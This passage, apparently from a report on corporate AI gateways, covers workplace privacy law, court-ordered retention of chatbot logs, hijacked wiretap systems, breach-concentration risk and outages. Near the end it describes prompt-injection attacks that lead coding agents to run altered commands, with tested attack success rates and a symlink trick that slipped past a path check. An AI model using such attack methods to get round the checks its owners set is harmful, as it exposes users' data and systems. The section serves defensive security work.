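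The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the stored text, and the UK has kept a very similar law. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting the text and must not collect more than its purpose requires. Workers' consent rarely counts as that basis, because few people can freely refuse a request from their employer. Information about health and union membership has extra protection, which is a problem for an employer that archives everything, because it can't know in advance which prompts will contain such information. According to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch* (2025), the British data protection regulator also stresses that monitoring must be necessary, proportionate and transparent.

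### Fines for monitoring workers

A fine in Italy suggests that a company cannot avoid these rules by keeping only metadata. In April 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined the Lombardy Region, a regional government, €50,000 for how it kept records of its staff. ADVANT Nctm's *Metadata, the Italian Data Protection Authority intervenes* (2025) reports that Lombardy had kept browsing logs for 365 days and email metadata for 90 days without the safeguards that Italian labour law requires. It had also not assessed the risks to privacy.

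Lombardy replied that it used the data only for technical purposes, such as spotting anomalies and supporting users, according to Freshfields' *Retention of employee metadata*. Companies give much the same reasons for keeping gateway logs. The authority, Garante Privacy, ordered Lombardy to keep browsing logs for at most 90 days before anonymising them, encrypt the email metadata and restrict who could see it. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025) notes that a private company would have faced a considerably higher fine. The authority opened the inspection on its own initiative, so no employee had to complain first (Garante Privacy, 2025).

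Other regulators have ruled on more intrusive monitoring. France's regulator fined a property company €40,000 for using software that tracked staff on their computers from September 2021 to October 2022 (Arthur Cox, *Employee monitoring at work*, 2025). In a decision dated 21 May 2025, the Italian authority fined the motorway operator Autostrade €420,000 after it used an employee's Facebook posts and private chats to justify disciplinary proceedings (EDPB, *The Italian SA imposes fines of 420 000 EUR on Autostrade*). None of these cases involved an AI gateway, but the reasons for the fines don't depend on which program collected the data.

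Workers can use data protection law to request a copy of what their employer holds. Portolano Cavallo's *Corporate email and employee rights* describes an Italian case, decided in March 2026, that began when a former employee of the insurer ITAS Mutua asked for the entire contents of his work email account. The inquiry found that the insurer kept email backups for five years after people left and browsing logs for twelve months, and had not disclosed either practice. A former employee could request an archive of prompts in the same way.

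Once the relevant duty takes effect, the EU AI Act will require employers to tell workers about high-risk systems, including AI intended to monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour. This would probably include a gateway that used a model to score Osei's prompts for productivity, but probably not a filter that searches for credit card numbers.

### The weaker position in the United States

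The United States has no national equivalent of the GDPR. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting other people's messages unless one party consents. Employees commonly consent by accepting the company's computer policy when they join. The act also gives a company wide freedom to read messages stored on a system it provides.

Some states require employers to tell staff about monitoring. New York, for example, has since 2022 required employers that monitor electronic communications to notify new staff in writing and get a signed acknowledgement. A notice law doesn't require the employer to have a good reason or choose a less intrusive method, so a company could comply with a one-page notice and then archive every prompt.

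Union activity has firmer protection. US federal labour law forbids most private employers to spy on workers who are organising, even if those workers have no union yet. An employer could therefore lawfully keep an archive of prompts but break the law by searching it for workers' plans to organise. The workers might never find out, because the search would leave no trace outside the employer's systems.

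### Why courts can demand stored prompts

An employer may also have to show its records to outsiders. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records the other controls if the effort is proportionate to what is at stake. A company can seldom refuse just because the records are confidential, though a court can limit who sees them. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting material that might be relevant. It generally doesn't have to produce records it never made.

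The copyright lawsuit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 shows how broadly these rules can apply. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely, even though the people who wrote them had no part in the case.

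According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and companies that used OpenAI's models through its API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with a zero data retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. If a company's gateway used an API account without such an agreement, OpenAI would have kept the company's prompts even if the gateway logged nothing.

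OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force in June, as Law360 reported. The two sides later agreed to end it. As of 26 September 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) lifted the duty to keep new logs. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, apart from data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains the news companies had listed.

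### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The news companies still had no copy of the preserved logs, and they wanted to analyse how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The two sides settled on a sample of 20 million conversations from the tens of billions that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business, but then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over.

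OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations connected to the news companies' work. In its court filing, OpenAI (2025) cited the companies' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The judge ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, after removing details that identified users. She reasoned that the other conversations also mattered because OpenAI's fair use defence relied on showing what people normally do with ChatGPT.

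OpenAI replied that removing names does not make a conversation harmless. Its process was not designed to remove source code, trading strategies or medical details that did not directly identify someone. Removing names may also fail to hide the writer. OpenAI pointed out that after AOL published the anonymised searches of 650,000 people in 2006, two New York Times reporters identified one of those people.

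Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) explains that he thought three protections were enough together: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting the use of the data by court order. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein saw a weaker privacy interest here because users had voluntarily given their text to OpenAI and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep the logs.

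In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million, again without identifying details (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models repeating protected text. In July the news companies asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

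### When a company's own AI logs became the target

One dispute in the same lawsuit was much closer to the situation of a company with a gateway. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for the logs of New York Times staff who used ChatExplorer, the paper's internal AI tool. In September 2025 Judge Wang refused, because the logs were neither relevant nor proportionate to the needs of the case (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025)). Reviewing and producing them would have taken three months and cost nearly $1 million, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Won’t Order Production Of NYT’s AI Chat Usage* (2025).

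The ruling offers other employers only limited reassurance, because it depended on the logs' lack of relevance to a copyright defence, and logs might be central to another lawsuit. If Osei's employer dismissed someone who then sued for discrimination, the manager's prompts from the week before the dismissal would be an obvious request, since they might include one asking a model to make the dismissal letter sound neutral. The archive might help that employee, and it might equally help an employer whose former programmer had taken its code to a competitor.

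A policy of storing nothing gives strong but incomplete protection. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start saving visitor data that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory. A court could in principle order a gateway to do the same, but the prompts that had already passed through would be gone, and the party seeking the order would have to persuade a judge that future prompts justified the burden.

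A criminal investigation can be less visible to a company than a lawsuit. If the company rents its gateway from a vendor, American investigators may serve the vendor with a warrant and ask a court to temporarily forbid it from telling the company. If the court agrees, the company would have no chance to object before the vendor handed over the text.

### Wiretapping systems that outsiders took over

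Governments have long required telephone companies to have lawful-interception systems, which let police with legal authority tap phones. Like a gateway, such a system gives authorised people access to other people's communications at a single point. Outsiders have exploited these systems in two publicly known cases.

The first case began in Athens in 2004, around the time of the Olympic Games. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. An earlier software update had added call-tapping functions to these Ericsson-made exchanges. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that normally handles police requests for taps, so its staff had no ordinary way to see that a tap was running.

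The planted software used those functions to copy calls from more than 100 phones to a set of prepaid mobiles. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. The tapping continued until March 2005. It was discovered because an update the intruders made to their software in January accidentally stopped some customers' text messages from arriving.

Nobody at Vodafone had wanted to tap anyone, but the intruders needed only an existing wiretapping function and a way to switch it on. Similarly, an intruder with administrator access to a gateway could turn on prompt logging at a company that had deliberately left it off.

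The second case became public in October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American telecommunications companies and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Investigators call the group Salt Typhoon. In a joint statement that November, CISA and the FBI confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. They had also stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

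That statement doesn't establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls, so this case is weaker evidence that interception equipment can be used against its owners than the Greek case is. But the copied requests could have been valuable by themselves, because a foreign spy service could use a list of the people the FBI is watching to decide which of its agents to withdraw. In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which no intermediary can read.

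### The argument over exceptional access

Security researchers had warned about this danger when governments proposed extending the idea to encrypted messages and devices. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, examined "exceptional access", meaning a requirement that companies keep a way for authorised officials to read encrypted data. They made three main objections:

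- Modern messaging programs delete the key to each conversation soon after use, so a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. Exceptional access would require some way to recover them.
- It would make systems more complicated, and each new feature can interact with existing ones to create flaws.
- Whoever held the means of access, whether a company or an agency, would become an attractive target, because a thief who stole it could read everyone's data.

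They also asked which governments would get access. A company that sells phones in many countries could hardly give access to the United States and refuse it to other governments.

James Comey, then director of the FBI, told the US Senate the same month that investigators were increasingly unable to read evidence about terrorism and child abuse, even with a court order. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, responded to the security objection in 2017. He argued that companies already kept central access when it suited their business, for example to scan emails for advertising, manage security keys or recover forgotten passwords, and that nobody called those systems reckless.

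An AI gateway fits Rosenstein's description fairly well, because companies install one voluntarily and accept the risk in return for control. That makes his point stronger than many cryptographers would like, but the thefts from Okta and LiteLLM's users show that the risk isn't small. The FBI also weakened its case by exaggerating the problem. It repeatedly said that it couldn't open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once.

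Only part of the argument against exceptional access applies to a gateway that an organisation chose for itself. The organisation can remove the gateway, decide what it stores and exempt some staff, while a legal mandate would bind everyone, including people with good reason to fear their government. The gateway also doesn't weaken encryption for anyone outside the organisation. The objections that access adds complexity and creates an attractive target still apply in full, because what a thief could gain doesn't depend on who authorised the access.

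The employees, however, did not choose the gateway. Osei may lose the job by refusing to use it, so the arrangement is more like a mandate for Osei than for the company. The company may not have chosen to help the police either, but once it holds readable text, officials can ask for that text without a new law about encryption.

### Whether being watched changes what people ask

People may also avoid asking things if they think someone is watching, which researchers call a chilling effect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, looked for one after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the NSA's mass surveillance of the internet.

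Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", using a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media. He then compared their monthly views between January 2012 and August 2014. After the revelations, traffic to these articles fell by roughly 20%, and a rising trend became a falling one. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation.

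The study counted views without tracking individual readers, so it can't show who stopped reading or why. Some of the decline could reflect a quieter year, because interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Penney studied one event without random assignment, so other changes around June 2013 might also have contributed.

An anonymous reader of an encyclopedia is also in a very different position from an employee with a named account. The effect at work could be stronger, since an employer knows who asked and can dismiss them. Or employees might ask a chatbot on their own phones instead, as the workers in Deloitte's research who hid their AI use may have done. A large company could test this by telling staff at some randomly chosen offices that it would store their prompts, telling the others that it would not, and comparing how many questions each group asked about health, mistakes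 and complaints. The company would need to compare only totals by subject, since reading individual prompts would change what it was trying to measure.

### The employer's case for monitoring

Other people's privacy is at stake as well as employees'. If a nurse pastes patients' records into an unapproved chatbot, the patients lose control of their data and cannot prevent it. The hospital can prevent this only if it can see what its staff send. Some employers, including American brokerage firms, are also legally required to keep business communications.

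Monitoring can also protect workers. If an agent deletes a customer database under Osei's login, the gateway's log may show that a misleading instruction in a file caused the deletion. Without that log, Osei could get the blame. An employee who complains that a colleague used a company AI tool to write harassing messages may need the log to prove it.

A gateway is also less intrusive than some alternatives. It records only what people send to AI systems, while software that takes regular screenshots captures private email, banking and anything else on the screen. An employer that would otherwise install such software on every laptop could reasonably argue that the gateway does less harm, and Bărbulescu's fourth question covers this kind of choice.

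These arguments are strong when the employer looks for something specific, such as patient numbers or a stolen password, and tells staff what it looks for. They are much weaker as reasons to let line managers browse a year of prompts labelled with employees' names. For example, a hospital can stop patient records from leaving its systems without learning which nurses are applying for other jobs.

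## How one shared gateway changes the likelihood and size of loss

An employer that uses its gateway only to look for patient numbers or stolen passwords still sends every team's text through one place. If each team kept its own keys and records, thieves would have to break into every team's system to get everything. A shared gateway may make breaches rarer, but one breach could expose the whole company's data. A small model shows when sharing a gateway lowers the average loss.

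### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to put all its teams behind one gateway. The values below are invented and only show how the parts fit together.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 20 |
| p | Yearly chance that a team suffers a breach without the gateway | 2% |
| r | The same chance with the gateway | 0.5% |
| L | Loss from one team's breach | $100,000 |
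| q | Yearly chance of a breach at the gateway, which exposes every team | Unknown |
| k | How many times worse the harm is because the data are joined | 2 |
| B | Yearly benefit of oversight, such as faster investigations | 0 or 0.2 L |

The gateway lowers p to r because provider keys no longer sit on laptops and a filter removes some secrets. The factor k is above 1 because a thief can combine what different teams sent. For example, R. Osei's prompts might contain a database password, while another team's prompts explain how to reach that database from outside.

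Without the gateway, the expected yearly loss is npL, or 0.4 L. With it, the company expects to lose nrL through the teams and qknL through the gateway, and it gains B. The gateway therefore reduces the expected loss when

nrL + qknL − B < npL

Moving nrL and B to the other side and dividing by knL gives a limit on q:

q < (p − r)/k + B/(knL)

With no oversight benefit, the limit is (2% − 0.5%)/2, or 0.75%. A benefit of 0.2 L adds 0.2/(2 × 20), or 0.5 percentage points, and raises the limit to 1.25%. This company comes out ahead only if thieves break into the gateway less than once in 133 years on average, or once in 80 years with the benefit. A gateway only as safe as one team, at 2%, would leave it worse off.

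The limit depends heavily on k, and the evidence for k is rough. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites industry data in which the median cost was $77,200 for a breach of one organisation and $999,500 for an incident that spread to others. Incidents that spread hit about eight other organisations for each one where they began, so the cost was 13 times as high for about nine times as many victims, which suggests a k of about 1.4. At the 95th percentile, the cost was 26 times as high, which suggests a k of nearly 3. Without an oversight benefit, these values would put the limit at about 1.1% and 0.5%. The data compare organisations, not teams within a company, so they show only that 2 is a reasonable guess for k.

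### Fewer breaches, but a much larger worst case

If q is 0.5%, the gateway passes the test even without an oversight benefit. But the gateway also changes how likely the company is to have a loss in a given year and how large that loss could be.

| | No gateway | Gateway with q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss, ignoring B | 0.4 L | 0.3 L |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 33% | 10% |
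| Chance of losing 4 L or more in a year | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Cost of a breach at the gateway | None | 40 L |

The 33% combines the 20 teams' separate risks. Each team has a 98% chance of avoiding a breach in a given year, so the chance that all 20 avoid one is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Without a gateway, the company should expect a breach about every three years, usually costing $100,000. With the gateway, it can expect one about every ten years, but a breach at the gateway itself would cost $4 million, equal to 100 years of average losses without the gateway.

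A company that could survive losing $1 million but not $4 million might sensibly refuse the gateway, even though the gateway lowers its average loss. With the gateway, the company would face about a 5% chance of ruin over ten years. Without it, ruin would require more than ten teams to suffer breaches in the same year, which is practically impossible if the breaches are independent.

The teams' losses may not be independent, though. Twenty teams without a gateway could all use the same coding assistant or install the same library, as many victims of the March attack on LiteLLM did. Shared software doesn't change the average loss, but it makes several teams more likely to have losses in the same year, so the company without a gateway is more likely to have a very bad year than the table suggests.

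The company also can't learn q from its own experience. If q were 5% a year, far above either limit, a gateway would still have a 77% chance of going five years without a breach, so that record is weak evidence that q is low.

### Attackers choose the richer target

The model treats q as fixed, but thieves put more effort into targets that hold more. Geer, Jardine and Leverett describe a mathematical model of how criminals choose targets for malware. In their model, if Windows and Mac computers were equally easy to attack, rational criminals would ignore Macs until Macs made up about a sixth of the market.

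More attacks can cancel out a better defence. In a hypothetical example by Geer, Jardine and Leverett, a small firm stops 75% of attacks and a large one stops 99.9%. If the small firm would face one attack a year on its own, it is safer moving its security to the large firm only if the large firm faces 287 or fewer attacks a year. With more attacks than that, the large firm's chance of stopping them all falls below 75%.

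By the same arithmetic, if the company's gateway stops 99.9% of serious attacks, q exceeds 0.75% once it faces more than seven a year. If it stops 99.99%, the threshold rises to 75. This calculation overstates the risk from repeated attacks because it treats them as independent. Ten attackers who try the same repaired flaw will all fail, and a defender who notices one intruder can prepare for the next.

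What the gateway stores affects both q and the harm. If the company keeps prompts for a year instead of a month, a thief could get up to twelve times as much text, so the gateway is more worth attacking. The oversight benefit probably rises much less, because most investigations start with recent events. The company could therefore exceed its limit just by changing a retention setting.

A large operator may still defend the gateway better than 20 teams could defend themselves. It can employ specialists, and watching many customers can help it recognise a new attack sooner. Geer, Jardine and Leverett accept this advantage for antivirus companies and email filters. They also cite a study of 300 organisations in which large ones fixed flaws more slowly than small ones, taking 47 days longer to fix half of the flaws that nobody was yet exploiting. A buyer should therefore ask how quickly even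 a large operator installs fixes.

### When one vendor serves thousands of organisations

A customer of a hosted gateway can use the same formula, but q is then the yearly chance of a break-in at the vendor multiplied by the share of customers the attackers go on to exploit. That share varied widely in the vendor breaches of 2020 to 2025. If a break-in happens in 4% of years and the attackers pick out 5% of customers, q is 0.2%, well within the limit. If the attackers use one program to copy every customer's logs, q is 4%, and the gateway fails the test by a wide margin.

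The number of other customers doesn't appear in the formula, so each customer can sensibly ignore it, but it matters to anyone who has to deal with all of them at once. Suppose 5,000 companies each run their own gateway with a q of 0.5%. An insurer that covers them all would expect about 25 gateway breaches a year, usually between 15 and 35. If the companies all use one vendor with the same q, and a break-in there exposes everyone, the average is still 25 a year, but the insurer would face 5,000 claims together about once every 200 years on average. Few insurers hold enough money for that, and there would not be enough investigators to help every victim.

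A market of small AI gateway vendors isn't necessarily safer than one large vendor. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) modeled providers that look after financial clients' money and data while an attacker looks for a way in. Competing providers charged less but also spent less on security, so they could be more vulnerable than a single provider. Clients still preferred several providers, while the providers preferred to merge. A single provider was also inefficient, because it spent too little on security in a small market and too much in a large one. The model covers financial firms, and AI gateways may behave differently.

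### The monoculture argument

Security researchers had this debate about Microsoft Windows long before AI gateways existed. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, argued that Windows had become a monoculture, like a field planted with a single crop. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. An attack that worked on one computer would therefore work on nearly all of them, and worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the computers they reached were so alike.

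The argument depends on the difference between redundancy and diversity. A spare computer protects against a random fault, such as a broken disk, but not against an attack on a flaw that both computers share. Protecting against that attack requires a different kind of computer. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. The trade association that published the report had already criticised Microsoft in competition cases, but it said that the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

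One of those researchers later published a serious reply to his own side. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still thought that monocultures were dangerous but found three flaws in the argument, partly thanks to his long-standing opponent Marcus Ranum:

- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, repairs and surrounding networks. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
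- Diversity is expensive. Experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two.
- Two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties in a traditional potato crop, and they give an attacker two sets of flaws to choose from.

Suppose the company splits its 20 teams evenly between two gateways, each with the same q and k as before. A breach now causes a loss of 20 L instead of 40 L, but there are two gateways to break into, so the average loss stays the same. Splitting lowers the average only if each gateway attracts fewer attackers or joins less data. It raises the average if the same staff defend two gateways less well than they defended one. Either way, splitting halves the largest single loss, provided that one attack can't open both gateways.

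The 2003 argument is strongest under that condition. Two copies of LiteLLM that both installed version 1.107.0, the malicious release of October 2026, would have failed together, because they would have been redundant but not diverse. Schneier's worry about a second set of flaws matters most when an attacker can move from one gateway to the other, and much less when the two are properly separated.

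Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues also made an exception that favours a central gateway. They worried mainly about millions of home computers with unskilled owners, and wrote that society could protect unique, valuable targets by concentrating its defences on them. A company's own gateway is closer to one of those targets, but a gateway program that thousands of companies run, each with its own inexperienced administrator, is closer to the monoculture.

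### The CrowdStrike outage

A shared product can also fail for many customers at once without an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon program, which runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. The Stack reported grounded flights, cancelled cancer operations and frozen cash machines.

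CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that could refer to 21 pieces of information when the Falcon program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike can update Falcon's detection rules without changing the program itself. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never tried to read it. The new rule on 19 July required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing item, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the rule because it was written to expect 21 items.

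CrowdStrike could have found the problem on a small number of computers if it had released the rule in stages. The update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of installations of the affected type to be back online. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and let customers choose when they receive new rules.

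The outage supports both sides of the monoculture debate. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, as defenders of diversity would predict. But TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that the crash affected under 1% of Windows computers, so a shared operating system was not enough to cause it, and the affected computers also shared a security product. They caused so much disruption because some belonged to hospitals and airlines, which suggests that a vendor's market share is a poor measure of the harm it could do.

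Cloudflare had two similar failures in 2025. Its *Code Orange* (2025) explains that both followed security-related changes that the company sent to its whole network within seconds. The 18 November outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes. Some customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that had also failed.

The expected-loss model should also include outages. If they cost the company 0.1 L a year in lost work, the oversight benefit shrinks by that amount, and the limit on q falls from 1.25% to 1%.

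### Whether to block or allow traffic when a gateway fails

A system "fails closed" if it blocks traffic when it breaks, and "fails open" if it lets traffic through. When Cloudflare's bot detector broke in November 2025, the network dropped visitors' traffic. Cloudflare later decided that it should have let it through, since a few unwanted bots would have done less harm than an outage.

An AI gateway may face this choice when only one of its checks has stopped working. Products differ in what they do by default, even on the same gateway:

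- A check from the security company Gray Swan has 30 seconds to respond. If it fails, the request goes ahead unchecked and the gateway logs the failure, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*.
- LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a check that returns an error instead of sending unscanned text to the model.
- Palo Alto Networks' check also blocks requests by default when its service is unavailable, as LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* explains.

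Microsoft's agent platform, Copilot Studio, allows even less time. Companies can connect an outside service that approves or blocks each tool call. If the service doesn't decide within one second, the agent carries out the call unless administrators have chosen to block such calls.

Failing open often looks better if only average losses are compared. Suppose 200 programmers each lose $20 of work for every hour without their assistants, so blocking costs $4,000 an hour. If the filter normally prevents one $100,000 leak in every 2,000 hours, an unchecked hour costs only $50 on average. But an attacker who can overload the filter can choose when it fails, then send the malicious request unchecked. If the filter fails closed, the same attacker could stop everyone's work.

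The right choice therefore depends on what the traffic can do. Osei's question about an error message can probably go through unchecked, but an agent that can delete customer records should wait. If a new set of rules caused the fault, the gateway can instead go back to the last settings that worked. Cloudflare (2026) now does this, which it calls "fail stale", and chooses between open and closed only if those settings are unavailable.

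None of these settings helps if the whole gateway stops. *The AI Gateway Is the SPOF Nobody Named* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post about this "single point of failure" (SPOF), argues that a gateway outage is worse than an outage at an inference provider. The gateway is what switches requests to another provider when one fails, so that fallback is lost when the gateway itself stops. The gateway may also hold the only keys that programs could use to reach a provider directly.

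The post recommends an emergency route with separate keys, stored somewhere the gateway doesn't control, and a practice run every three months. This route skips the filters and logs, so using it means failing open for the whole company. It also creates a second set of powerful keys, which a thief could use without leaving any trace in the gateway's records.

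## Ways to limit what a gateway can see, keep and do

A company has little control over how many thieves attack its gateway, but it can limit what they would find there. It can send and store less text, restrict what a stolen provider key can do, and check commands somewhere the gateway can't interfere. Several of these measures also make oversight harder, because removing details from a log that a thief could use usually removes details an investigator would need.

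| Asset | Measure | Attack it stops or limits | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Removing secrets on the laptop | Theft of those secrets at the gateway or beyond | Very little |
| Text | Logging only metadata | Theft, insider searches and court demands for old prompts | The cause of most incidents |
| Text | Logging a sample of sessions | Theft of most old prompts | Any session outside the sample |
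| Text | Short retention | Theft of prompts older than the limit | Evidence of intrusions discovered late |
| Text | Encrypting logs with a key the customer holds | Theft of logs from the vendor | The vendor's own searches |
| Text | Requiring two people to open logs | Misuse by one insider | Speed |
| Text | Relaying text inside an enclave | Reading or changing of text by the operator | Every check at the gateway that needs text |
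| Text | Checking text inside an enclave | The same, except for what the verdicts reveal | The text behind each verdict |
| Provider keys | Narrow scope, short life and separate storage | Large bills and long use of a stolen key | Nothing |
| Commands | Approval on the laptop | Altered commands that break a rule or look wrong to a person | Nothing, though programmers lose time |
| Commands | Signed answers | Any change made after the answer leaves the provider | The gateway's ability to edit answers |
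| All | Canary credentials | None, but they can reveal a theft | Nothing |

### Sending and storing less text

The surest way to protect the database password in R. Osei's configuration file is not to send it. A program on the laptop could replace "plum-harbor-92" with a placeholder before the request leaves, then restore the real password if a tool call needs it.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company whose gateway checks prompts for sensitive data before any outside company receives them. Depending on the application, the gateway blocks the prompt, masks the data, or swaps in a realistic value of the same format and restores the original in the answer. Detection is probabilistic, and its accuracy varies with the type of data.

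That arrangement would protect the data from a thief inside an inference provider, but the gateway would still read the original. The program has to run on the laptop to keep a secret from the gateway, which means the company must maintain it on every device. Stand-ins can also hide information the model needs to answer the user's question. If the invoice export failed because the database rejects hyphens in passwords, a model that sees a stand-in without hyphens can't find the fault.

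If a company's gateway logs only metadata, an intruder can't steal old prompts from its logs. An intruder with administrator access could still turn on prompt logging, so any change to that setting should trigger an alert in a system that the gateway's administrators don't control.

Logging only a sample of sessions is a compromise that works better for finding common problems than rare ones. Suppose a company keeps the text of 2% of sessions, chosen at random. If 200 sessions a month contain customers' card numbers, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one session installed a malicious package, the chance of that session being in the sample is 2%. Samples also need as much protection as full logs, since the prompts stolen from Together AI were test samples.

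Short retention can also delete records a company needs to investigate a break-in. Okta found its intruder after 18 days, so a 30-day archive would have covered the whole break-in. The same archive would have been little help in investigating the SolarWinds attackers, who went unnoticed for about 23 months. A company could keep text for 30 days and metadata for longer. The metadata would show whose sessions an intruder could have reached, but not what was in them. The company would also have to stop deleting relevant text once it expected a lawsuit.

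If a vendor hosts the gateway, the customer can hold the only key that decrypts the logs. The vendor encrypts each entry with a public key, which cannot decrypt it, and the customer keeps the matching private key. Someone who steals the vendor's archive, or an investigator who serves the vendor with a warrant, then gets only encrypted data. In a weaker version, the vendor's software can ask the customer's key service to decrypt a log whenever it needs to read one. An intruder who controls that software can make the same requests until the customer notices and cuts off access. Neither version protects text while it is passing through the gateway.

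Within a company, two people can each hold half of the key, so an administrator who wants to look up a former partner would need an accomplice. As LiteLLM's October break-in showed, this fails if one intruder can act as both people. The two halves need to be on separate devices, and no single administrator should be able to waive the rule. Waiting for the second person also slows the response to an attack, and one intruder whom Anthropic studied took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Letting one person open the metadata immediately would reduce the delay.

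### Limiting what a stolen provider key can do

Measures that protect provider keys don't interfere with oversight, so companies have little reason to avoid them. A company can start by replacing its single key for each provider with one key per team, each with its own spending limit and list of permitted models where the provider offers these controls. A theft that might go unnoticed on the whole company's bill would then stand out on one team's, and the company could cancel that team's key without cutting off other teams. A thief who breaks into the gateway could still take every key.

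Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. The criminal who used a stolen AI key for about three weeks would have had at most an hour with a key that expired hourly. But an intruder who stays inside the gateway can collect each new key as it arrives. The gateway must also prove its identity to get a new key, and if it uses a permanent password to do this, a thief will look for that password instead.

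The October version of LiteLLM read provider keys from the gateway's database. A separate key store would have kept them out of that database and its backups, although malware on the gateway could still have requested them one by one. It is safer to have a second, much simpler program add the key after the request has left the gateway. Malware on the gateway could then run up charges while it was active, but it couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

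### Checking commands away from the gateway

Osei's laptop is the last place where anyone can stop an altered command. Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose allowlists and screening programs that run on the user's computer, and these missed some attacks, particularly those designed to get past them. In a narrower approach, the owner decides in advance what an agent may do, and a program outside the model enforces that decision.

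*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested this kind of enforcement with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, 18.5% of 750 attacks succeeded. With full enforcement, none of 750 did, so the true rate is probably below 0.5%.

Another test used permission tokens, which the owner approves for specific actions, such as deletions inside one folder. The program refuses any deletion without a valid token. An earlier version compared file paths only as text, so it could miss a symbolic link inside the approved folder that redirected to a location outside it. The newer version follows the link before deciding whether to allow the deletion.

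These attacks tried to mislead the model, whereas a dishonest gateway changes the command after the model has written it. The same enforcement should help in both cases, because the program checks the command against the owner's permission, whoever wrote it. How much it helps depends on how narrow the permission is. If Osei has allowed the assistant to install any package, it will install `csv-toolz`. Allowing only `csv-tools` would prevent this, but Osei would then have to approve every new package. The company should also avoid distributing the rules through the gateway, because an attacker there could loosen them before altering a command.

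A provider's signature would reveal the change to `csv-toolz` without anyone having to judge whether the package looked suspicious. But the gateway could no longer remove personal data from an answer, since any edit to signed text would invalidate the signature. It could still block the whole answer. Until the major providers sign their tool calls, most customers have to rely on local approval.

### Planting secrets to catch a thief

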